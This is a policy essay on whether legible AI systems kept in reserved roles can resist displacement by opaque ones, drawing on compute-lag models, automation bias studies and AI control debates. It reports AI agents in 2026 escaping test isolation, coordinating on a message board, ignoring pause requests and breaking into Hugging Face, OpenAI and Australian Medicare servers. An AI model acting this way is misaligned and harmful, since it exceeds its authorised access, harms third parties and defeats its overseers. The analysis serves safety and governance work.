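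Opaque systems also have more data to learn from because far more people use them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a small example. Claude Code is a programming assistant that can run commands on a user's computer. In auto mode, a second AI checks each command and blocks the risky ones, so the user no longer has to approve each one. Anthropic tested this checker on attacks devised by Apollo Research, an AI safety firm, and used the results to strengthen it. The share of attacks that got through fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic also examined flagged sessions from customers who had agreed to the use of their data. A legible checker with a few hundred customers would produce far fewer such sessions, and its vendor might not be able to pay for similar attack testing.

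Suppose, using invented figures, that the reserved roles bring in 2% of all AI revenue and that legible and opaque developers spend the same share of their revenue on research. Opaque developers would then have 49 times as much to spend. If a legible system also needed ten times as much compute to reach the same ability, legible developers could achieve only what opaque developers could with 1/490 of their budget.

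Revenue can also turn into political support. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) expects AI companies, their workers and the businesses that depend on them to form a bloc with money, influence and a shared interest in expansion. Such a bloc could press governments to open reserved roles to opaque systems even if the legible ones were working well. He also expects people harmed by AI to form an opposing bloc.

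Opaque systems have less of an advantage in jobs where data from general use aren't relevant. For example, millions of conversations contain little about how one region's grid behaves when two lines fail at once. The grid operator has that data and could choose to share it only with developers of legible systems. Legible systems are at a greater disadvantage in overseeing other AI systems, because general use improves the systems they would oversee.

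### How far behind a legible system would be

Let g be the factor by which the effective compute of the best opaque systems grows each year, counting better algorithms as well as more chips. A legible system that needs k times as much compute for equal ability performs like an opaque system with a kth of its compute. Opaque systems passed that level L years earlier, where g^L = k. The lag is therefore

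L = ln k / ln g.

The table gives the lag for two invented growth rates.

| Compute multiple k | Where the value comes from | Lag if g = 10 | Lag if g = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.15 | Riggs's worst case for a tensor architecture alone | 3 weeks | 7 weeks |
| 10 | Invented | 1 year | 2.1 years |
| 100 | Lower estimate for weight-sparse models | 2 years | 4.2 years |
| 1,000 | Upper estimate for weight-sparse models | 3 years | 6.3 years |

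The last two rows assume that results from small models hold at frontier scale. In the last column, slower progress lengthens the lag in years, although the gap in ability is the same.

If g and k both stay at 10, the legible system stays one year behind. In a fixed-standard role, an adequate legible system arrives a year after an adequate opaque one and then remains adequate. In a contest role, the overseer always faces a system with ten times its effective compute.

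The formula assumes equal budgets. If legible developers can spend only a fraction f of what their rivals spend, the lag becomes ln(k/f) / ln g. With k = 10 and f = 1/49, from the invented budgets above, the lag is 2.7 years. The lag would grow if general use kept widening the difference in revenue.

The lag would also grow if k rose with ability. Suppose k starts at 10 and doubles each time the legible system's ability, measured by the compute an opaque system would need to match it, rises tenfold. While opaque systems gain a factor of 10 a year, legible ones would gain only about 5.9, because the rise in k would use up part of their added compute. The lag would lengthen by nearly three months every year, reaching two years after a little over four years, when k would be 100.

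To find out whether k rises, researchers could train legible and opaque models at several sizes, ideally spanning a factor of a thousand in compute, and compare how much compute each kind needs to reach the same scores. For example, hypothetical ratios of 10, 11 and 10 at three levels of ability would suggest a constant multiple, while 10, 30 and 90 would suggest a widening gap.

The researchers would have to hold legibility fixed, for example by requiring that the same share of weights have an explanation that holds up when tested on new text. Otherwise the larger models could keep up by becoming less legible. The researchers should also measure the multiple in both power engineering and protein folding, because it could stay flat in one and rise in the other.

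### Approval without checking

Staff can have good reason to ignore a legible system. Suppose an operator has to decide, many times a year, whether to open a circuit breaker. The legible system recommends the right choice 90% of the time, an opaque assistant does so 98% of the time, and their errors are unrelated (these figures are invented). They disagree in 116 of every 1,000 decisions, and the assistant is right in 98 of those. Staff who kept track would sensibly learn to side with the assistant. The legible system would then change no decisions, even in the 18 cases where it was right and the assistant was wrong, which are the cases the operator bought it for.

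People also defer when they have less reason to. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. This bias leads people to follow wrong advice (errors of commission) and to miss problems the system didn't flag (errors of omission). *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 1999 study by Skitka and colleagues in which flight crews followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves, and cross-checked less when automation was present.

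Before making auto mode the default, Anthropic tested how well people catch dangerous commands. It hired 1,053 paid testers for what they understood to be a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more other requests. The automated checker blocked 89% of the same commands and did no worse in longer sessions.

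The company was justifying a change to its own product, and the testers had less to lose than real users because they weren't working on their own projects. But ordinary use showed a similar pattern. Claude Code's users approved 97% of requests to run a command. That figure is weak evidence alone, because most requests are harmless, but the same users rejected 39% of Claude's plans. People evidently do consider some proposals, and they may do so more when proposals are less frequent and cover more. This supports reserving roles with few decisions for legible systems, and is a reason not to ask a person to approve every step in a role with many decisions.

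Deference also depends on how much effort checking takes and who is doing it. In an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, with 2,784 participants, people were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort or when they viewed AI more favourably. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), 3.9% of cadets at the United States Military Academy followed incorrect AI advice, compared with 9.0% of members of the public. That experiment did not test whether people noticed what the AI had missed, and the cadets might have done no better at that.

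The medical evidence is mixed. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation in which 223 healthcare professionals were less accurate with wrong AI advice than with no AI advice. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) reports that wrong advice misled even physicians trained to use AI. He cautions that the evidence of harm comes from single studies or studies with weak designs, and can't show how large or lasting the effect is.

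*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in ordinary care, compared the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's assessment with those of doctors who didn't. A statistical classifier could barely tell the two sets of notes apart, which is good evidence that the doctors weren't copying the chatbot's text wholesale. The trial doesn't show how they would have responded if the chatbot had made a dangerous error.

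People can also come to rely less on a system they are supposed to use. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 2018 study by Stevenson, who found that judges in Kentucky adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations but later moved back towards their old habits. A legible system with a legally reserved role could lose influence in the same way, even if no opaque system competed with it.

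Legibility reduces automation bias only if it makes checking easier. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, explanations don't consistently reduce the bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice, and people defer more as an output becomes harder to verify. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier research showing that explanations reduce excessive reliance when verifying an answer is easy compared with solving the task alone. A legible system would therefore protect a control room more by helping staff quickly test an opaque adviser's proposal than by giving them a long, readable argument for a different one.

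Staff may also lose the ability to check an AI's advice. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that overseeing automation weakens the skills that oversight requires, and that people are least prepared for the rare events in which they are needed most. Sánchez reports one study in which the share of unassisted colonoscopies where doctors found adenomas (growths that can become cancerous) fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after the doctors began using AI routinely. This before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes. But if the effect is real, a utility that had relied on an opaque adviser for years couldn't count on its staff to operate without it, which would make the adviser harder to withdraw.

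Operators can design systems to counter these habits. One method requires people to record their own decision before they see the AI's. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) cites research showing that this reduces excessive reliance, but also that people prefer designs without this step, trust them more and rate them more highly. A utility would therefore have to impose the method on staff who would rather not use it. Another option is to give the legible component a binding veto, as the simple controller has in Simplex, so that it can block an action without staff having to agree.

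Anthropic solved its version of the problem by removing the person from most approvals. Given the test results, that was probably safer, but it is also an example of displacement, since an opaque checker now does a job that people used to do. The company still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. A reviewer would handle such requests better if they were rare than if they arrived after 50 routine ones.

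A legible AI that replaced the human reviewer might also defer to opaque systems. *Trusting the Tool* studies whether a language model looking for security flaws in software relies too much on the assurances of an automated analysis tool. It tests remedies borrowed from research on people, including independent verification and committing to a judgement first. A legible overseer that takes its evidence from an opaque system faces a similar risk, although people could at least see that reliance in its reasoning.

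### Rivalry between firms and between states

People may also lift a restriction they imposed because they fear losing to a competitor that has no such restriction. Gwern gives the example of American military drones, where he sees signs that operational pressure was leading human supervisors to approve decisions without real scrutiny. He notes that by 2019 Pentagon papers were discussing autonomous weapons that people could audit only afterwards, and he expects competition with Russia and China to weaken human control further. This is one writer's reading of scattered evidence, but it concerns a role in which the government had repeatedly promised to keep a person involved in the decision.

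*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, argues that people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete directly with autonomous agents. A utility that used only legible systems might therefore first face competition from a neighbouring utility whose engineers used better, opaque assistants. The neighbour would not appear to have handed a reserved role to a machine, and the first utility could copy it without formally changing anything.

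Rivals can sometimes keep a restriction that each would like to escape. Suppose two countries each gain 3 a year while both keep legible systems in a reserved role, and 1 a year if both abandon them. A country that breaks the agreement alone gains 5 until the other notices, after which both abandon it for good. Let δ be the weight that each country gives to next year's gain compared with this year's. If the other country notices within a year, keeping the agreement pays when

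δ ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5.

If a breach takes two years to notice, δ² must be at least 0.5, so δ must be at least 0.71 (all these figures are invented). Agreements on legibility would be hard to police, because an inspector can more easily confirm that a legible system is running than that the staff follow it. The calculation fails if a short lead could give one side a permanent advantage, since the other side could then no longer retaliate.

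### Gradual disempowerment

The pressure need not come from a particular rival. Kulveit et al. (2025) argue in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* that people could permanently lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without any sudden takeover by AI. Institutions respond to people partly because they depend on people's work and decisions, and that dependence weakens as AI replaces both. Losses in one area reinforce losses in another, because economic power shapes politics and culture, which also shape the economy.

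If this is right, a role would stay reserved for legible systems only while voters, regulators and customers had enough power to insist on it, and opaque systems in general use would reduce that power. The restriction could lapse even if no opaque system had ever performed better in the role.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a forum post that describes itself as rough notes, disputes the conclusion. It argues that people would still own the capital that AI made productive, could tax whatever AIs earned, and would remain the main consumers of culture. It also argues that the leaders of a few powerful states and AI companies would probably not all lose control if they had truthful AI advisers, because they would be few enough to coordinate and would have strong reasons to. It suggests that the convincing versions of the scenario either depend on misaligned AI or leave power with a few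 people. The post gives a rough guess that everyone losing power despite solved alignment is about ten times less likely than either of those outcomes.

Much of this criticism assumes that developers can build AI that reliably pursues what people intend. Reserved roles are a proposal for a world where developers can't yet do that, or can't tell whether they have. The post accepts that if alignment weren't solved, competition would push people towards relying on misaligned AI, and the forces protecting people would be much weaker. The outcome it calls more likely, a concentration of power, could also threaten the restriction. A small group might keep legible systems where opaque ones endangered the group and drop them where only other people bore the risk.

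The post also argues that a gradual problem leaves time to respond, because people would understand it better as it developed. This argument is more convincing when people can see the displacement, such as when a utility replaces its controller, than when staff slowly stop checking. Regulators would notice the decline in checking only if they measured it, for example by inserting false recommendations and counting how many the staff caught, much as Anthropic did.

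Jedlička objects that the scenario treats society as passive. Its feedback loops all reinforce the loss of control, and it leaves out the resistance that new technology has often provoked. He cites the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in England in 1811 and 1812, and the Writers Guild of America's demands in 2023 for rules on AI. He also expects countries to diverge, with the European Union and China controlling AI more tightly than the United States, so that any loss of influence would be uneven across the world.

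On this view, a campaign could save a reserved role or create a new one. Jedlička offers mechanisms and historical analogies but doesn't estimate how often resistance succeeds. He grants that the Luddites' direct effect was often short-lived and that current protests are too small to halt the spread of AI. Differences between countries could help legible systems by preserving them in some places, or hurt them by giving other countries a rival to cite as a reason to loosen their rules. The EU's decision to postpone its duties for high-risk systems shows that stricter jurisdictions can also relax their requirements.

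### Advanced chess

In advanced chess, each player is a person working with a chess program, so its history shows what people contribute as the software improves. Gwern describes three stages. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By the late 1990s and early 2000s, players who weren't grandmasters let the program do most of the playing and won by picking well among the moves it suggested. In that period, a person with a program was stronger than the program alone. Around 2007, by his account, wins increasingly came from human mistakes that the opposing program could exploit, such as clicking on the wrong square. Human players now mostly prepare openings for their programs before the game.

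The date is approximate because it rests on a description of how play changed, not on a count of games between teams and unaided programs. The general pattern is still plausible. A person helps when they can sometimes see what the program misses. As the program improves, this happens less often, but the person keeps making mistakes at much the same rate, and once those mistakes outweigh the insights, the person makes the results worse. In the circuit-breaker example, a person who overrode the assistant whenever the legible system disagreed with it would have made the results worse, causing 98 errors for every 18 prevented.

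Sánchez describes a medical trial with a similar result. Doctors with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76% on written cases, against 74% for doctors without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 92%, so access to a stronger system didn't give the doctors its ability. Sánchez notes that this was the only randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis in his review, and that it didn't involve real patients.

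In a large Swedish trial of breast screening, by contrast, readers supported by AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard reading by two people, and had 44% less reading to do. The trial shows that people working with an AI can do well at a bounded task, but it doesn't show whether the AI would have done better alone, because no group was screened by AI only.

A chess opponent searches for every weakness, so a player who is slightly worse than the opposing program loses, even with play that would have beaten everyone a decade earlier. A power grid isn't an opponent trying to exploit its operator's mistakes. A person with a legible tool would lose to a modern chess program, but that is weak evidence about whether they could run a substation.

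The comparison with chess is closer for defending a control system against an attacker, and closest for oversight, where the supervised system may be looking for a mistake by the overseer. But chess programs benefit from fixed rules, a clear result to every game, and developers' ability to test them on as many games as they like. An overseer judging a new kind of plan has none of these advantages, and neither does the opaque system that might replace it.

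The role humans still have in chess is also a useful model. Players contribute before the game, when they have time to think. Infrastructure engineers could likewise set the safe limits and test the backup in advance, and leave the moment-to-moment decisions to a machine.

### How opaque systems could help legible ones keep their roles

Progress in opaque systems could also help legible ones by lowering the legibility tax. With g at 10, reducing k from 10 to 2 would cut the lag from a year to less than four months. But progress lowers the tax only if it helps legible systems more than opaque ones. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* describes a scenario in which millions of AIs work on alignment for years at more than 100 times human speed. If they were willing to do good work, they could attack many of the engineering problems that make legible models expensive. They could just as easily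 spend the time improving opaque models, and developers would probably earn more from that.

Writing proofs is the safest way for an opaque model to help, because people can check a proof without trusting the model that wrote it. Once an opaque model has proved that a simple controller keeps a generator within its limits, the operator can run that controller without the opaque model, though the proof is only as reliable as its description of the generator.

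Opaque systems could also train legible ones, as Riggs proposes. The smaller, legible model could learn from many examples that the larger one generates, including simulations of emergencies that are rare in real records. People could then inspect the legible model directly. But a mistake or deliberate flaw in the larger model could still pass to the legible one, and in current sparse models it might lie in the 85% of weights that lack a robust explanation.

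Opaque systems help least when they explain their own decisions, because people would then depend on the system whose reliability they were trying to establish. As with Kim and Lee's translator, the explanation might not show how the system reached its answer. An operator who relied on such explanations would have a legible record of each decision, but the opaque system would be making the decisions, which comes close to displacing the legible system.

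Technology can also stay in use for reasons that have little to do with being the best. The Boeing 777 carries control laws from the older 747 because engineers knew how they behaved. Replacing certified equipment means collecting new evidence, retraining staff and accepting responsibility for whatever goes wrong, so a modest gain in performance may not justify the change. More broadly, Jedlička argues that earlier choices become hard to reverse because organisations have paid for them, built routines around them and coordinated with others who made the same choice. For example, the British Parliament settled a dispute over railway track width with the Gauge Act of 1846, and the standard it chose became hard to change.

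This kind of inertia protects whichever system is adopted first. A legible controller that a regulator approves before opaque rivals have a record of safe operation could stay in service for decades. But the lag calculation suggests that, where k is large, the opaque system will usually be ready first. If the role is open to it then, the same sunk costs and routines will protect it from a legible system that meets the standard later. The postponement of the EU's duties gives opaque systems more time to become the established choice.

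## Is holding the reserved roles enough if general use is left to others?

Suppose legible systems keep every reserved role, running the power grid, overseeing other AI systems and doing the alignment research. Opaque systems would still do everything else, often on networks that connect to the same equipment. Two incidents in 2026 show how harm can start outside the reserved roles and spread.

### Two break-ins that nobody ordered

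In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. One test, ExploitGym, asks an AI agent to exploit a flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden answer. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company meant the agents to work separately and offline, but let them download software through an internal service. The agents found flaws in that service, used it to reach the internet and left one another messages there.

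Some agents then searched online for answers to the test. One found login credentials that users of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, had left in public view. The agents used these and some previously unknown software flaws to run their own commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtain a limited amount of private data. Greenblatt (2026), of Redwood Research, reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July and that 700 joined the attack.

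Most of the agents already had the flag, because the test's public code made it easy to work out. They continued because a published paper described a second check on how an agent had found the flag. OpenAI's own version of the test had no such check, so the break-in did not improve their scores. The agents also rarely gave up. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board.

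The agents later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. An AI overseer or alignment researcher might well run on machines like these, and it could be fully legible while another system controlled the computer it ran on.

In the Australian case, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in Australia's parliament. On 19 June the agent turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and ran commands on the server through the public reporting page. It read parts of internal files and settings and wrote a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*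 (2026) adds that, according to the defence minister, the portal held only aggregated figures.

OpenAI recorded the incident in August after reviewing billions of past runs. It emailed the agency responsible on 10 September, 83 days after the break-in. The email went to a public mailbox for security tips, where staff found it a day and a half later. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed its delay to "validating and investigating the facts".

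In both incidents, an agent with an unrelated task broke into another organisation's computers because they might hold a useful answer. Neither incident stopped a power station or a hospital, but an agent researching electricity demand could have the same reason to break into a grid operator's computers.

### What a legible defender would have changed

The flaws at Hugging Face and in the Australian government were in conventional software, such as the program that processed datasets and the page that served statistics, so using legible AI there would not have removed them. Proofs about how that software behaves, the work ARIA now emphasises, would have helped more.

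A legible monitor might have noticed the intruder sooner, but an opaque one could have too. Australia is investigating why its government's systems missed the breach. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that an opaque monitor, a language model sorting the company's security alerts, flagged the intrusion. AI agents then went through more than 17,000 recorded events and reconstructed the attack in hours, a job that usually takes days.

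Hugging Face had only one attack to reconstruct, so it could probably have used a legible analyst that needed ten times as much compute. A much weaker analyst would have been a bigger problem. The attackers had spread through several internal clusters over a weekend, so the defender had to connect scattered clues quickly. Its success depended on how strong it was relative to the attackers.

The company first tried leading commercial models for the analysis, but their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests. It instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), on its own computers. It advises other defenders to vet a capable model before they need one. Staff could vet a legible system more thoroughly, so one would suit this purpose if it were strong enough.

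Legibility would have helped most on the attackers' side. Much of the reasoning the agents wrote out was readable. One described using the leaked credentials as "arguably unauthorized", then noted that it still had to find a solution. OpenAI uses AI monitors to read such reasoning in many of its training runs, but it had not switched them on for these tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate may be too favorable, since OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring.

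An internal team had also noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who responded to a related outage in July didn't know how significant these signs were. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several signs and failed to act on them. A legible monitor would have had the same problem, because a clear warning helps only if it reaches someone who can stop the test.

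The incident is therefore good evidence for the value of readable reasoning, but mostly in the models being tested. The reserved-role proposal puts no requirement on those models unless a legible system oversees them. If further training made their reasoning unreadable, as it did in OpenAI's grade-school mathematics experiment, the developer would have broken no rule.

### The strategy-stealing assumption

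Even if nobody broke into anything, people who relied on legible systems might gradually lose influence to whoever controlled stronger ones. Paul Christiano gave the main reason to hope otherwise in his 2019 essay *The strategy-stealing assumption*.

Christiano describes an argument by Jessica Taylor, another alignment researcher, that if unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and people control the other 99%, people should end up with about 99% of the influence over the future. The people can be divided into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI. If every group can gain influence as effectively as the AI does, then by symmetry each group ends up with the same share as the AI.

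The argument assumes that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain long-run influence, a group of people with similar resources has an equivalent strategy that works about as well. The influence they gain must also be flexible, so that they can decide later how to use it. This is called the strategy-stealing assumption, after an argument in game theory. In noughts and crosses, for example, the second player can't have a strategy that always wins, because the first player could make any opening move, then use that strategy and win instead.

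People need AI systems of their own that serve them and are about as good as the other AI at finding and carrying out strategies. They don't have to watch that AI and copy its moves. If alignment reduces performance only slightly, the side with more resources can keep its lead without defeating anyone.

Legible systems confined to a few roles would meet these conditions poorly. Because of the legibility tax, they get less ability from each unit of compute. They are also kept out of most of the activities that bring influence. An unaligned AI might gain influence by trading, designing chips, writing popular software or lobbying governments. People could match it only by using AI for the same work, and the proposal leaves them with opaque systems there. Success in a reserved role is also hard to convert into influence elsewhere. A utility that runs its grid well for ten years earns a good reputation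 and a steady income, but it doesn't gain much say over who builds the next generation of AI.

A difference in growth rates can overcome a large lead. Suppose, with invented figures, that people who use only legible systems start with 99% of all resources and increase them by 5% a year, while a rival with opaque systems starts with 1% and grows by 30% a year. The rival catches up within 22 years. If both grew at the same rate, the first group would keep its 99% share indefinitely.

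This comparison may be wrong to count opaque systems as part of the other side. Most people who depend on a legible grid controller would also use opaque assistants at work. If those assistants reliably do what their users want, general use adds to people's influence. This argument fails to the extent that opaque systems pursue something else, which is hard to measure because they are opaque.

### Objections to the assumption

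Christiano himself listed many ways the assumption could fail, and some of them apply even if people have aligned AI for every job. Unlike software, people need food, air and a tolerable climate. If an AI threatened to release a deadly pathogen, people would gain little protection by acquiring a pathogen of their own. Copying works best for strategies that build something, such as a better factory, and works badly for destructive ones.

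People may also be unwilling or unable to use a strategy. Hugging Face complained that its investigation of the July attack ran into the safeguards on commercial models, while no usage policy bound the attacker. Persuasion is lopsided too, because an AI can try to change what people want, and people it has misled may use their share of influence for its purposes.

Taylor's argument also depends on each of the 99 groups doing as well as the AI. If the groups spend their resources fighting one another, the AI gains. The message board suggests that agents may pool their work more easily than people do, though the July agents sometimes blocked one another's attempts and ignored requests to pause.

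However, people with 99% of the world's resources could outlaw some strategies and pay for inspectors, which might be cheaper than copying them. They could therefore keep their influence even if the assumption is false, provided that they could detect what they had banned and agree to act against it.

### Three ways to lower the total risk

The dangerous period is the time during which developers can build AI powerful enough to cause a catastrophe but can't reliably make it safe. Let r be the yearly chance of a catastrophe that starts in a reserved role, q the yearly chance of one that starts in general use, and T the length of the dangerous period in years. If the risks are independent and stay constant, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

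1 − [(1 − r)(1 − q)]^T.

Keeping legible systems in the reserved roles lowers r. The table uses invented figures and generously assumes that legible systems reduce r to zero.

| Case | r | q | T | Chance of a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque systems everywhere | 1% | 4% | 20 | 64% |
| Legible systems in the reserved roles | 0 | 4% | 20 | 56% |
| The same, and one role shortens the period | 0 | 4% | 5 | 18% |
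| The same roles, with limits on general systems | 0 | 1% | 20 | 18% |
| A shorter period and limits | 0 | 1% | 5 | 5% |
| A shorter period, but general use becomes riskier | 0 | 15% | 5 | 56% |

With these figures, most of the risk remains even if the reserved roles are perfectly safe. People who think a few roles could still be enough expect one of those roles to reduce T. Those who want limits on general systems aim to reduce q. Others doubt that anything done inside a few roles will change either number much.

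### A role that ends the dangerous period

Hubinger names three ways a safe AI could reduce existential risk beyond behaving well itself. It could serve as a model for other developers, help with later alignment research, or give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead so large that rivals could no longer stop the owner from getting its way. The owner could then use that advantage to make everyone safer.

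The best argument that the reserved roles are enough is that some roles matter far more than others. A legible system that found a cheap way to align any AI would reduce the risk from systems it never touched, and would need to hold its role only until then. The same is true of a system that made it possible to halt dangerous development. Carlsmith calls such intermediate goals "waystations". His examples include an automated alignment researcher, and AI that helps states evaluate risks and negotiate and enforce a global pause. He adds that AI may not help much with a pause if the main obstacle is a lack of political will.

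Hubinger's overview also mentions persuading governments to coordinate by demonstrating that any advanced AI is likely to be unsafe. Legible systems might help produce evidence that outsiders could check. The 2026 break-ins were an accidental demonstration of this kind. OpenAI called the July incident a "warning shot", paused some training and temporarily held back its largest planned run, but those steps fell far short of ending the danger.

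A decisive advantage is hard to gain with a less capable system. If opaque rivals are two years ahead in effective compute, a legible system can give its owner a decisive lead only in an area they haven't pursued, or if they stop. An owner with such a lead would also hold enormous power, and a legible AI doesn't ensure that the people directing it have good judgement.

The discovery itself may do harm if it makes advanced AI easier to build, as Hubinger warned about STEM AI. In the last row of the table, the decisive role cuts the dangerous period from 20 years to five, but its technology raises the yearly risk of general use from 4% to 15%, which cancels almost all the benefit.

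Carlsmith is sceptical of a related idea, the "pivotal act", which means using AI to take one action that saves the world. He objects that the idea tends to assume disaster is the default, and that thinking about separate acts can mislead people about what improvement requires. Better forecasting, research sharing and enforcement may each lower the risk a little, and a legible system could contribute to several of them without holding a decisive role.

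### Limits on general systems

Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, would rather limit the most dangerous systems directly. In Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*, he argues that developers should not build AI that is highly autonomous, highly general and highly capable at once. They could still build what he calls Tool AI, which has one of these properties, or two if it is built with much greater care. AlphaGo, for example, is very capable but narrow.

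Aguirre expects people to lose surprisingly little. Narrow systems already exceed people at particular tasks, and scientists with good tools could speed up medicine and physics. He accepts that cures would take longer and calls this a real drawback. But he argues that people who wait can still get the benefits later, whereas a disaster caused by rushing may be permanent. He also tells governments that a race to superintelligence would decide only "which nation superintelligence gets first".

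His proposal allows black boxes in tool AI, as long as no component comes close to general superhuman ability and people can monitor the whole system. For autonomous systems he wants a guarantee, which he defines as a probability that something will happen and a reason to believe that probability. Legible systems could then take the roles where people need the strongest reasons to believe it.

Reserving roles for legible systems and limiting opaque ones would support each other. Without a limit, a legible overseer has to keep up with opaque systems that improve every year. If a limit stopped that improvement, the standard the overseer had to meet would be closer to fixed. A legible system that started two years behind could then catch up in about two years if its own effective compute kept growing as before.

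However, Aguirre's plan includes caps on compute, and a uniform cap would hurt legible systems most, because they need more compute for the same ability. To avoid this, lawmakers would have to exempt legible systems or limit ability and autonomy instead, and compliance with either rule is harder to check than a count of chips and hours.

Limits would also have to cover work inside laboratories. Both the Medicare and Hugging Face incidents happened during internal tests, and the main model in the July attack was never meant for release. Rules that apply only when a company sells a product would have missed them. After the Medicare incident, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*, the Australian cabinet accepted a plan to make companies report misaligned behaviour immediately and to create a regulator that can evaluate models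 and impose penalties. The government intends to put the plan into law in 2027. It would give the state earlier warnings but wouldn't limit what anyone may build.

Open-weight models are a further difficulty. Aguirre wants strong restrictions on releasing powerful models because users can remove the safety measures. But Hugging Face used an open-weight model to analyse the attack against it after commercial models had refused, so a strict rule could deprive defenders of a useful tool. Time is also short, because OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to soon reach abilities comparable to those of its July agents. Aguirre thinks Tool AI is probably manageable only while it stays comparable to the best systems available when he wrote, and today's best systems are far more capable.

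### When general use decides the outcome

Those who think reserved roles can't be enough point to the amount of activity outside them. The review that uncovered the Medicare incident covered billions of runs at one company. At an invented rate of one break-in per hundred million runs, a billion runs would still cause ten. Most of the attacked organisations would have nothing to do with the reserved roles.

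A cautious developer can't change this alone. Carlsmith compares AI development to several teams exploring a dark cave where some surfaces carry slime that releases poison gas when touched. A careful team can use a flashlight to find the slime and a lamp to melt it, but each team may hurry because it fears that another will get ahead. If any team touches the slime, the gas also reaches the teams that avoided it.

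The harm may also come without a catastrophe. If the gradual disempowerment argument is right, a grid run by legible AI might keep working perfectly while the people it serves lose the ability to decide what it is for. The table's formula omits this harm because it counts only sudden events.

The main reply is that general use may be safer than these incidents suggest, because the agents in both cases lacked the usual protections of public products. OpenAI later tested how readily a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the software and instructions surrounding the public version of ChatGPT could cut the rate more than 100-fold. This is the company's own result from one kind of test, and it can't show how models would behave on tasks nobody has thought to test. But it suggests that developers can sometimes greatly reduce the risk from opaque systems without making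 their internals legible.

### The conditions for each position

Holding a few reserved roles is enough if general use is already fairly safe. Suppose the risk of catastrophe from general use fell from 4% a year to 0.04%, while opaque systems in the reserved roles still carried a risk of 1% a year. Over 20 years, putting legible systems in those roles would cut the chance of a catastrophe from about 19% to under 1%. If general use is dangerous, holding the roles is enough only if work in one of them can end the dangerous period, a legible system can do that work before opaque rivals make it impossible, and the result doesn't spread dangerous technology faster than ways to control it. The most plausible candidates for such a role are alignment research and enforcing a pause.

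If no legible system can do a decisive job soon enough, but governments can still detect and stop the most dangerous development, then holding the reserved roles must be combined with limits on general systems. The limits would have to bind the leading countries and companies, cover internal experiments as well as products, and last long enough for legible systems to catch up. They would also have to leave developers of legible systems enough compute to do so.

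Keeping legible systems in every reserved role is not enough if opaque systems in general use pursue goals other than their users' and governments can't or won't restrain them. It also fails, though more slowly, if those systems obey their users but people hand over so many decisions that they can no longer take them back. In both cases, the outcome depends on who can still change how general use works, and legible systems confined to the grid or the laboratory give people little power to do that.
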